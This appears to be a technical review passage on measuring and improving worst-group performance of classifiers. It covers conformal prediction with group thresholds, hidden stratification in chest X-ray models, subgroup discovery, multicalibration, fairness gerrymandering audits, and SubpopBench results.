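Even a precise accuracy figure can hide differences in the kinds of errors a model makes. For example, a model might give each patient a score and flag a disease when it is above 0.55, with group B's scores equal to group A's plus 0.2.

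| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of patients with the disease | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Scores of patients without it | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 |
| AUROC | 15/16 | 15/16 |
| Accuracy | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Sick patients missed | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUROC is the same in both groups because adding 0.2 to every score does not change the order of the scores. But at the shared threshold, the classifier misses a sick patient in group A and flags a healthy one in group B. Raising group B's threshold to 0.75 would give both groups the same errors without retraining, though it would not improve the ranking in either group. Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern between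 race groups in chest X-ray models.

Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. If a model detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, its accuracy is 85% in a group where half the patients are sick and 89.5% in a group where 5% are. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who are really sick, falls from 89% to 30%. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin cancer model's accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, mostly reflecting how common malignancy was in each group, while its AUROC did not differ significantly. Most WGA benchmarks define groups by class as well as attribute, which removes the effect of prevalence on accuracy, but the resulting scores don't measure precision, which can fall as WGA rises.

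### Prediction sets and coverage

A classifier can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which this prediction set contains the correct class. Conformal prediction is a way to reach a chosen coverage, such as 90%, with any trained classifier:

1. Take n labeled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each a score of one minus the classifier's probability for the correct class, so that a high score means a poor prediction.
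3. Sort the scores and use the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.7, a class enters the set when its probability is at least 30%. An image with probabilities of 80% for "landbird" and 20% for "waterbird" gets only "landbird", while one with 60% and 40% gets both. If new images come from the same distribution as the n examples, the sets have at least 90% coverage on average, but this guarantee does not apply to each group separately.

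Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, published in November, tested what this means for worst groups. They used features from four pretrained networks, trained only the last layer with up to five methods, and aimed for 90% coverage. With CLIP features and ordinary training, the sets covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. These made up 2.5% of the examples used to set the threshold, so 91% coverage of all other images would have been enough to reach the overall target:

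0.025 × 51% + 0.975 × 91% ≈ 90%

The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group. For a new image on land, the method compares the score for "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score for "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. The method therefore requires the image's background label but not its bird label. The table shows worst-group coverage on Waterbirds, and its last two columns show the difference between the best and worst training methods.

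| Network | ERM, shared threshold | ERM, group thresholds | Range over methods, shared | Range over methods, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 points | 0.7 points |

On CelebA, a shared threshold covered 80% to 82% of the worst group under ERM, and group thresholds raised this to 88% to 89%.

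Most of the remaining shortfall from 90% arises because the minimum over groups is biased downward. Average coverage over the groups was 90.2%. Octadion and colleagues simulated a procedure with exactly valid coverage in every group and found an expected minimum of 87.0% for Waterbirds, close to the 86.6% they observed.

Group thresholds largely guarantee equal coverage across training methods, so the shortfall in worst-group coverage under a shared threshold is more informative. Robust training also reduces that shortfall. With CLIP features, last-layer retraining on group-balanced data reached 85.0% worst-group coverage with a shared threshold, almost the same as ERM with group thresholds.

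High coverage does not mean that the classifier can recognize the group. With two classes, a set containing both always covers the correct one but doesn't show which it is. Group thresholds increased the average set size for the worst group from 1.08 to 1.28 under ERM with CLIP features, so at least 28% of its sets contained both classes. With the best robust method, the average was only 1.16, so training still affects how informative the sets are.

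Larger sets can also make a tool less useful for the group that needs help most. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave prediction sets to people performing three classification tasks. The sets improved accuracy more for some groups than for others, and this gap was largest with group thresholds, which made the sets larger for difficult groups and smaller for easy ones. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size instead of coverage. Group thresholds make more sense when guaranteeing coverage for each group matters more than helping people decide.

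Group thresholds also need enough labeled examples in every group. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) notes that splitting the data makes coverage more variable. In Octadion and colleagues' simulations, expected worst-group coverage fell from 88.0% to 84.2% when the two smallest groups had 13 examples each instead of 250.

### When group membership is unknown or off limits

A serious objection to group thresholds is that they require the attribute of every new case, which a developer may not know or the law may forbid using. Octadion and colleagues therefore tested predicted attributes, using a simple classifier trained on the network's features. Worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the result with true attributes in 30 of 34 combinations of dataset, network and training method. But this approach still needs attribute labels in the training data. Placing a minority example in a majority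 group is also more harmful than the opposite error, because it usually gives the example too strict a threshold, while the opposite error only makes the example's prediction set larger. The attribute classifier's accuracy did not indicate where the method would fail, and one of the four failures occurred with an AUROC of 0.999.

Using predicted group membership can also distort an audit. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that estimates of racial disparities based on predicted probabilities of race can be biased when the outcome is related to race in ways the predictions do not capture.

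Predicting a person's gender or race raises privacy concerns that predicting the background of a bird photograph does not, because it assigns a sensitive label that the person may not have disclosed and that may be wrong. Octadion and colleagues recommend predicting such attributes only when the operator already holds them lawfully, or within an internal audit that does not affect decisions about individuals. They note that rules on sensitive data may prohibit these predictions regardless of accuracy.

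A developer who has group labels for the examples used to set the thresholds, but cannot use them for new cases, can apply the largest group threshold to everyone. Every group then has at least the target coverage, but groups the model handles well get larger, less informative prediction sets than they need.

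## How can failing groups that nobody listed be found?

Measuring performance group by group only covers groups that someone has already defined. A single class label often includes several kinds of case, and a model may do well on some and badly on others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification when the data do not record which kind each case is.

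The main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed a standard network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. A radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

| | With drain | Without drain | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
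| Share of pneumothorax cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 | – |

(The weighted average of the two AUROCs is 0.91, so the overall figure probably comes from a slightly different comparison.) The network seems to have used the drain as a cue, so it is least reliable for untreated patients. They need it most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign.

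Hidden stratification can occur without a shortcut. A hip fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, though only 38 cases were subtle. Hidden stratification is not inevitable, however. In 2021, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a more comprehensively trained network with an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and found no meaningful drop in performance in any subgroup they examined.

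Experts can look for such groups by listing more subclasses in advance or by reviewing errors, as the radiologist did. But a list can include only the subclasses its author knows about, and a reviewer may overlook a rare group. The attributes that hospitals record may not help either, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match them. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search.

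### Clustering a model's features

Subgroup discovery usually means clustering. GEORGE does this to create groups for training, but the same idea can help to examine a finished model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple version:

1. Take the test images of one class and compute the network's internal features for each.
2. Sort the images into k clusters of similar features, for each k from 2 to 5.
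3. For each k, consider the clusters with more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of these pairs, keep the one whose centers are farthest apart, and have an expert look at the images.

For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The network recognized abnormal images with metal hardware much better (AUROC 0.98) than those with degenerative disease (0.76), but the two clusters contained almost the same share of images with hardware (29% and 26%).

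One reason clustering a classifier's features can miss a failing group is that training teaches the classifier to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. If the features barely reflect how an image was taken, clustering them will not reveal that the classifier fails on images from certain scanners. *Domino* (2022) instead takes features from a separate model trained on images and text, and combines them with information about the classifier's errors. It needs access only to the classifier's outputs, not its internals.

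### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In October 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reported a large test of a simplified version of Domino. The researchers trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records about the patients and images. They computed CLIP features for each image and fitted 15 clusters to the validation images. They then assigned each of the 22,281 test images to a cluster. The probability that image x belongs to cluster j is proportional to

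$$\pi_j \times P(z(x) \mid j) \times P(\hat y(x) \mid j)^{w}$$

where π_j is the cluster's share of the data, z(x) the CLIP features, ŷ(x) the examined network's own prediction, and w the weight of that prediction. Suppose two clusters are equally common, and an image's features are twice as likely in the first but its prediction is ten times as likely in the second. With w = 0 the image has a 67% chance of belonging to the first cluster, and with w = 1 only 17%.

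The table compares the discovered groups with groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race, camera angle and other diagnoses.

| | Recorded attributes (17 groups) | Discovered groups (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Test images per group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Accuracy | 80% to 95% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity (share of enlarged hearts detected) | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
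| Groups whose accuracy differs significantly from the rest | 8 | 11 |

Many discovered groups were at least partly interpretable. The groups were most strongly associated with how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side. To test the method on known groups, the researchers added two artifacts to the images, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, both correlated with the disease label. The clusters separated all four combinations of the artifacts.

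### How much of the gap comes from the clustering?

The wide range of accuracies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clustering used the network's predictions. In the group with 61% accuracy, the network had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared) of 2%. It called almost every image positive, so its accuracy on the group is nearly the same as its precision. Precision is also low in the test set as a whole. The overall accuracy of 87%, sensitivity of 47% and specificity of 94% imply that about 15% of the images show an enlarged heart, which gives a precision of

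$$\frac{0.47 \times 0.15}{0.47 \times 0.15 + 0.06 \times 0.85} \approx 58\%$$

By the same reasoning, about 91% of the negative predictions are correct. Sorting the images by the network's answer alone would produce one group with 58% accuracy and another with 91%, almost the same range as the clustering found. When the researchers repeated the analysis with features from a medical model, they again got a group of mostly positive predictions with 61% accuracy.

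Positive predictions are also typical of the next two groups, which have accuracies of 76% and 77%. The other twelve range from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than for recorded attributes. The group with 76% accuracy scores above the overall results on two other measures. Its AUROC is 0.87, compared with 0.86 overall, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) is 76%, compared with 70% overall.

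The worst group's low AUROC of 0.67 was the only significant AUROC difference in the study. It too may partly reflect the selection, since images that all received high scores are harder to rank than a mix of high and low ones. The significance tests also treated every image as independent. Lotfinia and colleagues found that this can produce many false alarms in chest X-ray data. A fairer test would compare each group with other images that received similar predictions, or cluster the images without using the predictions.

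### The worst average over every group of a given size

A developer can also skip the search for specific groups and calculate how badly a model could do on any sufficiently large one. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, start with a set of attributes Z, such as age, race and clinic. Let μ(Z) be the model's expected loss for people with those attributes. The worst-case subpopulation loss is

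$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q} E_{Z \sim Q}[\mu(Z)]$$

where Q can be any subpopulation defined through Z that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. As in CVaR DRO, the maximum is the average over the worst fraction α, but here it averages μ(Z) instead of the loss on each individual example.

The difference matters when some errors are bad luck. Suppose ten patients fall into five pairs with the same attributes:

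| Attributes | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Young, clinic A | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Young, clinic B | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Middle-aged, clinic A | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Old, clinic A | 0.0, 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Old, clinic B | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 |

The average loss is 0.40. The two highest individual losses, 1.2 and 1.0, average 1.1, but they come from patients at different clinics. When patients are ranked by the mean loss for their pair, the worst 20% are the old patients at clinic B, and W is 0.9. For the worst 40%, W is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. If the highest acceptable loss is 0.8, every subpopulation with at least 30% of the patients is acceptable, because W for the worst 30% is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. Li and colleagues call this 30% threshold a certificate of robustness.

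Real data rarely contain many people with identical attributes. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the data to predict the first model's loss from those attributes, Z. They average the highest predicted losses on the rest of the data, correct for the second model's errors, then swap the two parts and repeat.

Their method can change which model a developer chooses. They compared four networks that identify land use in satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images taken up to 2013. One network had the lowest average loss, but another, based on CLIP, did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was 56% accurate overall and 38% accurate in Africa, while the others were 51% to 53% accurate overall and 31% to 33% accurate in Africa. For models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the loss on the worst 5% of patients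 was up to six times the average.

The resulting number doesn't show what the worst-off people have in common, and they may come from several unrelated groups. It also doesn't cover groups smaller than α, and it depends heavily on Z. If Z doesn't indicate whether an X-ray shows a chest drain, the method averages over patients with and without one, and the failure stays hidden. Including every detail of each case in Z avoids this, but the worst group may then be little more than a collection of the model's mistakes.

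### Groups that look fair one attribute at a time

Even when attributes are recorded, an audit that checks each one separately can miss a failing group defined by a combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population where all four combinations of race and gender are equally common.

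| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% accepted | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by race or by gender alone finds no difference. Kearns and colleagues therefore audit a whole family of overlapping groups, such as all the combinations of a set of protected attributes. A classifier passes if, for every group g in the family,

$$P(g) \times \left|\text{acceptance rate in } g - \text{overall acceptance rate}\right| \le \gamma$$

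In the example, each combination contains 25% of the people and differs from the overall rate by 50 points, so the product is 0.125. A similar definition compares false positive rates. Multiplying by group size makes the audit easier to estimate but more lenient toward small groups. With γ = 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population cannot fail the audit, however far its rate is from the overall rate.

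The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites experiments in which common fairness methods often met their constraints for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

An August 2026 audit of face classifiers found large accuracy differences of this kind. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict gender from photographs and measured accuracy for combinations of demographic attributes and visual conditions, such as brightness and sharpness. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50.

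| Dataset | Overall | Worst single visual condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% | 65.9% |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% | 91.4% |

Every group is a combination of attributes Aslam and colleagues chose in advance, although they describe their work as discovering hidden subgroups. They excluded very small groups without stating the minimum size. The reported 65.91% would fit 29 correct answers out of 44. If the group has 44 examples, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 51% to 78%. A 26-point gap would still be far too large to be chance, though picking the lowest of many groups probably exaggerates it.

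On CelebA, accuracy on the worst combination in the audit is higher than accuracy on blurry images as a whole. A group's average accuracy cannot be lower than the accuracy of every one of its parts, so the audit must have left out some combinations within the blurry images where accuracy is lower, perhaps because they were too small.

The best of the six remedies tried on the UTKFace ResNet-50 raised the lowest group accuracy to 74.19%. A group of 44 cannot produce this figure, but 23 correct answers out of 31 can, which suggests that a different group had become the worst. Each result comes from a single training run.

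### Auditing by learning

If any subset of 30 protected attributes can define a group, there are more than a billion groups, too many to check one by one. The main obstacle is computation. The amount of data is less of an obstacle, because the sample needed to estimate all the groups' rates at once grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues showed that the audit is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people. If it violates the criterion by γ for some group, a simple rule can predict its decisions with at least 50% + γ accuracy. In the example above, predicting "accepted" for black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, any rule with 50% + γ accuracy can be used to find a group with a violation of at least γ/2.

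This learning problem is hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes, so no efficient algorithm is likely to find every violation. An auditor can still search with ordinary learning algorithms, which often work well. Any violation they find is easy to check, but one may still exist if they find nothing.

Kearns and colleagues also use the search in training, where one algorithm repeatedly adjusts the classifier while another looks for the group with the largest violation. They tested this on data about communities and crime, with groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across these groups and still made useful predictions.

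### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply the idea of overlapping groups to predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance turn out to have the outcome. But those people might consist of 100 with a true chance of 50% and 100 with a true chance of 10%. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within every group S in a chosen family:

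$$\left|\,v - E[\,p_i \mid i \in S,\ x_i = v\,]\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here x_i is the prediction for person i, p_i is the true probability, and v is any value the model predicts. The full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

The algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value that violate this condition, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats. In the example, it would raise the predictions for the first 100 people from 30% to 50%. Each shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, and this one reduces the mean squared distance for those people by 0.2² = 0.04. The process must end because the distance cannot fall below zero.

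If each of the |C| groups contains at least a fraction α of the population, the number of labeled examples sufficient for this guarantee grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log |C|}{\varepsilon^{5.5}\,\alpha^{1.5}}$$

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number, but halving the permitted error ε multiplies it by 45. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A good learning algorithm for the family can speed up the search, but in the worst case the problem is as hard as the audit of Kearns and colleagues. Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much, because for any existing model there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error is at most 6ε higher.

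An audit that compares error rates can find a failure where multicalibration does not. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast that predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on 8 of 10 days in the first city and 2 of 10 in the second. The probabilities are right, so the forecast satisfies multicalibration. But the sunny days in the first city were given an 80% chance of rain, compared with 20% for those in the second, and the audit would count that difference as a failure.

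Multicalibration does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy either, because its groups can depend only on the input, not on the correct label. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of the 3,554 birds on land are waterbirds. A model that gives every bird on land a 1.6% chance of being a waterbird is calibrated for that background but classifies every waterbird there as a landbird. To prevent this, the groups would need to include one that separates the birds by appearance, such as "birds with webbed feet on land".

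### Confirming a discovered group

A developer has to measure a discovered group's accuracy on data that the search did not use, as with any worst group. The October study did this by fitting the clusters on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. But fresh data do not remove a bias built into the grouping rule, as with the group of positive predictions.

They also do not show that a description of the group is correct. One of the study's discovered groups consisted largely of men with a high body mass index (BMI), and the network detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group. The researchers suggest that doctors could assess patients with these characteristics manually. However, the network detected 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among all patients with a BMI above 40, about the same as among all patients. "Men with a high BMI" is therefore the wrong description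 of the failure, unless the combination matters in a way that neither attribute does alone.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that models which fail on a discovered group often do not fail on the full set of cases that fit the group's description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) had 15 people examine discovered groups of images. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fit it. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group.

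A more reliable check has several steps:

1. Describe the suspected group in terms that someone can apply without seeing the model's output, such as "has a pacemaker".
2. Collect new cases that fit the description, including those the model gets right, preferably from new patients.
3. Compare the model's sensitivity and specificity on these cases with its results on other patients, with confidence intervals and a correction for the number of descriptions tested.
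4. If the group does worse, change or remove the suspected cue where possible, and see whether the errors disappear.

The chest drain result is convincing partly because a radiologist labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set, not just the ones the network missed. The October study has a less successful example, a group with many pacemakers, which the researchers suspected had misled the network. But the network's balanced accuracy on the 200 test images with pacemaker labels was 70.0%, the same as on the whole test set. Training with group DRO on the discovered group raised accuracy on those 200 images to 73.2%, a small gain for so few images.

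Several discovered groups can fail for the same reason. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that repairing one failing group with 20 matching images from held-out data also improved performance on groups that shared some of its attributes.

Confirming that a classifier fails on a rare group can take a lot of data. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five points requires roughly 250 cases from the group. If the group makes up 2% of patients, finding that many cases requires screening about 12,500 patients.

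## Do benchmarks agree on which method is best?

Methods that balance the groups or classes do well on most benchmarks, but the best method varies from one benchmark to the next and sometimes changes when researchers rerun the same one. Much of the evidence comes from SubpopBench, a suite that Yang and colleagues published in 2023 along with their four kinds of shift.

### 20 methods on 12 datasets

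SubpopBench covers 20 training methods on 12 datasets: six of images, two of text, three of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the training with the best one using three random seeds. In total, they trained over 10,000 models.

They ran the comparison with group labels in both the training and validation sets, in the validation set only, and in neither. Their main results use no group labels, so methods that need groups, such as group DRO, treat the classes as groups. The table compares ERM with the best of the 17 methods that can run this way. It leaves out two medical datasets whose scores in the main results and the appendix are hard to reconcile. On the clinical notes, for example, ERM has a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 80.4% in the main results but 18.7% in the appendix, even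 though the appendix uses a more favorable way of choosing models.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Best method | WGA of best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | DFR | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | Balanced sampling | 74.1% |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | ReWeightCRT | 85.1% |
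| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | DFR | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.2% | Square-root class weights | 68.6% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | Three methods tied | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | Focal loss | 68.7% |
| NICO++ | Attribute and class imbalance, attribute generalization | 35.0% | DFR | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | CRT | 78.2% |
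| Living17 | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | ReWeightCRT | 33.1% |

CRT retrains the last layer with equal sampling from each class, and ReWeightCRT uses class weights in the loss instead. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly at all with attribute imbalance or attribute generalization. The setup explains part of this pattern. Without group labels, balancing methods can only balance the classes, which are already equal in size in ImageNetBG and Living17 and almost equal in MultiNLI. With group labels, group DRO raised WGA from 66.8% to 76.0% on MultiNLI and from 68.9% to 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR, so methods can help with attribute imbalance when the attribute is labeled. Attribute generalization remained hard even with labels, as no method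 beat ERM by more than six points on NICO++ or two on ImageNetBG.

Averaged over 12 datasets, DFR came first with 66.2%, just ahead of CRT with 66.1%, while ERM reached 59.9%. Without the Waterbirds dataset, CRT would lead DFR by 65.1% to 64.2%. DFR had an advantage on Waterbirds because it refits the last layer on the validation set, whose backgrounds are balanced.

To find out why these two methods did well, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the features and of the last layer separately. Balancing only the last layer raised WGA by 8.1 points on average under spurious correlations and by 11.9 under class imbalance, but did nothing for attribute imbalance. Balancing the features helped only with attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. They take this as evidence that ERM features are not good enough for every kind of shift, but a 1.1-point gain is weak support for that claim.

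### Choosing a model by its worst class

The most practical result is for developers who have no group labels for validation. Yang and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points each method's WGA fell below that of the best stopping point. The CXRMultisite dataset combines X-rays from two hospital collections.

| What the developer optimizes on the validation set | All 12 datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | Waterbirds | CXRMultisite |
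|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | 5.5 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| AUROC | 6.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Average accuracy | 10.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

Worst-class accuracy requires only the ordinary class labels, and it was the best criterion on 10 of the 12 datasets. It works on CelebA because the neglected group, blond men, belongs to the class with the lowest accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' ERM results, accuracy was about 86% for blond people and 97% for everyone else, so trying to raise the lower figure is also likely to help blond men.

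Selecting models by worst-class accuracy fails when a shortcut works equally well in every class, as the background does in the Waterbirds training set. Selecting by the smallest accuracy difference between classes fails for the same reason. A model's reliance on the background shows up in the Waterbirds validation set only because the backgrounds there are balanced. In CXRMultisite, the validation set is a random split that keeps the misleading link between hospital and diagnosis, and selecting by worst-class accuracy did little better than selecting by average accuracy.

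Some later work, such as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), has adopted worst-class accuracy as the criterion where group labels are missing. But researchers still commonly use group labels to select models, as Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did in their comparisons.

### Higher worst-group accuracy, lower precision

A method can also rank first on one measure and poorly on another. Across their trained models, Yang and colleagues found that WGA tends to rise with the average of the group accuracies. But as WGA rises, the lowest precision of any class tends to fall and calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) tends to grow, which they call a fundamental tradeoff.

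Their detailed results, here for models with group labels, show the tradeoff on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Method | WGA | Lowest class precision | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% | 0.984 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 8.0% | 0.981 |
| CelebA | DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 8.9% | 0.979 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 0.910 |
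| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 9.1% | 0.955 |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 7.1% | 0.974 |

The AUROC column suggests why. On CelebA it hardly changes, so the robust models are no better overall at ranking blond people above others. Much of their WGA gain seems to come from predicting "blond" more often, which finds more of the blond men but also mislabels more people with other hair colors. On Waterbirds, the robust models separate the two classes better, so both AUROC and precision rise. A developer who sees WGA rise while AUROC stays flat should check whether a different decision threshold would have produced the same gain.

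### Best on Waterbirds, second worst on NICO++

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared SubpopBench's published results across datasets and found that methods that score well on one often do not score well on others. WGA on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with WGA on CelebA, and negatively correlated with WGA on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, and the second worst on NICO++, with 23.7%.

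The example is striking, but it holds only in the results with group labels. In the results without them, DFR was the best method on both datasets.

WGA on NICO++ is also very noisy. The dataset has 60 classes and six settings, so the worst group is the lowest of 360 scores. Yang and colleagues planned 50 test images per group, or 18,000 in total, but the test set has only 17,483, so some groups are smaller. Several methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three runs, and CRT without group labels scored exactly 33.3% in all three. A score of 33.3% is impossible with 50 images, so the worst group may contain only a handful. In the labeled comparison, 16 of the 19 methods with scores fall between 36.7% and 43.3%, too close to rank on so few images.

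DFR did perform poorly on NICO++, though, since its average accuracy was also low (75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM). A likely reason is that DFR has to refit a classifier for 60 classes on at most 25 validation images per group.

### Three tests for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass three tests:

- **Ordinary training fails some group.** They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
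- **Methods get different scores.** The measure here is the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
- **Similar benchmarks rank methods alike.** Two benchmarks that pose the same problem should favor the same methods, and benchmarks that pose different problems may disagree.

The last test needs a measure of similarity. An obvious candidate is the mutual information between the label Y and the attribute A, which is zero when they are unrelated and grows as one predicts the other better:

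$$I(Y;A) = \sum_{a} P(a) \sum_{y} P(y \mid a)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid a)}{P(y)}$$

The mutual information between labels and attributes depends only on how often they occur together. Replacing every Waterbirds background with random noise would not change it, although no network could use the background any more. Blurring the birds instead would make networks rely on the background more, but the mutual information would still be the same.

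Bell and colleagues therefore define a measure that depends on trained models. They train one network with ERM and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{worst} \mid X_{worst}, M_{reweighted})}{P(Y_{worst} \mid X_{worst}, M_{ERM})}$$

If the ERM network gave a waterbird on land a 20% chance of being a waterbird and the reweighted network gave it 75%, K for that image would be ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ 1.32, which is also the published value for Waterbirds as a whole. A K near zero means reweighting makes little difference to the worst group, and a negative K means it makes the predictions worse.

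K behaved as intended in most checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds they built with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same K as the original. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by group DRO gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97).

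### Which benchmarks pass

The table lists the test results alongside Yang and colleagues' figures for mutual information. The last column shows how much the correlation between two benchmarks' scores drops for each unit of difference in K. This drop should be clearly above zero.

| Benchmark | Mutual information | K | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Drop in agreement per unit of K |
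|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.06 | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 0.37 | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.09 | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | – | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | 0.03 | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | 0.11 | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – |

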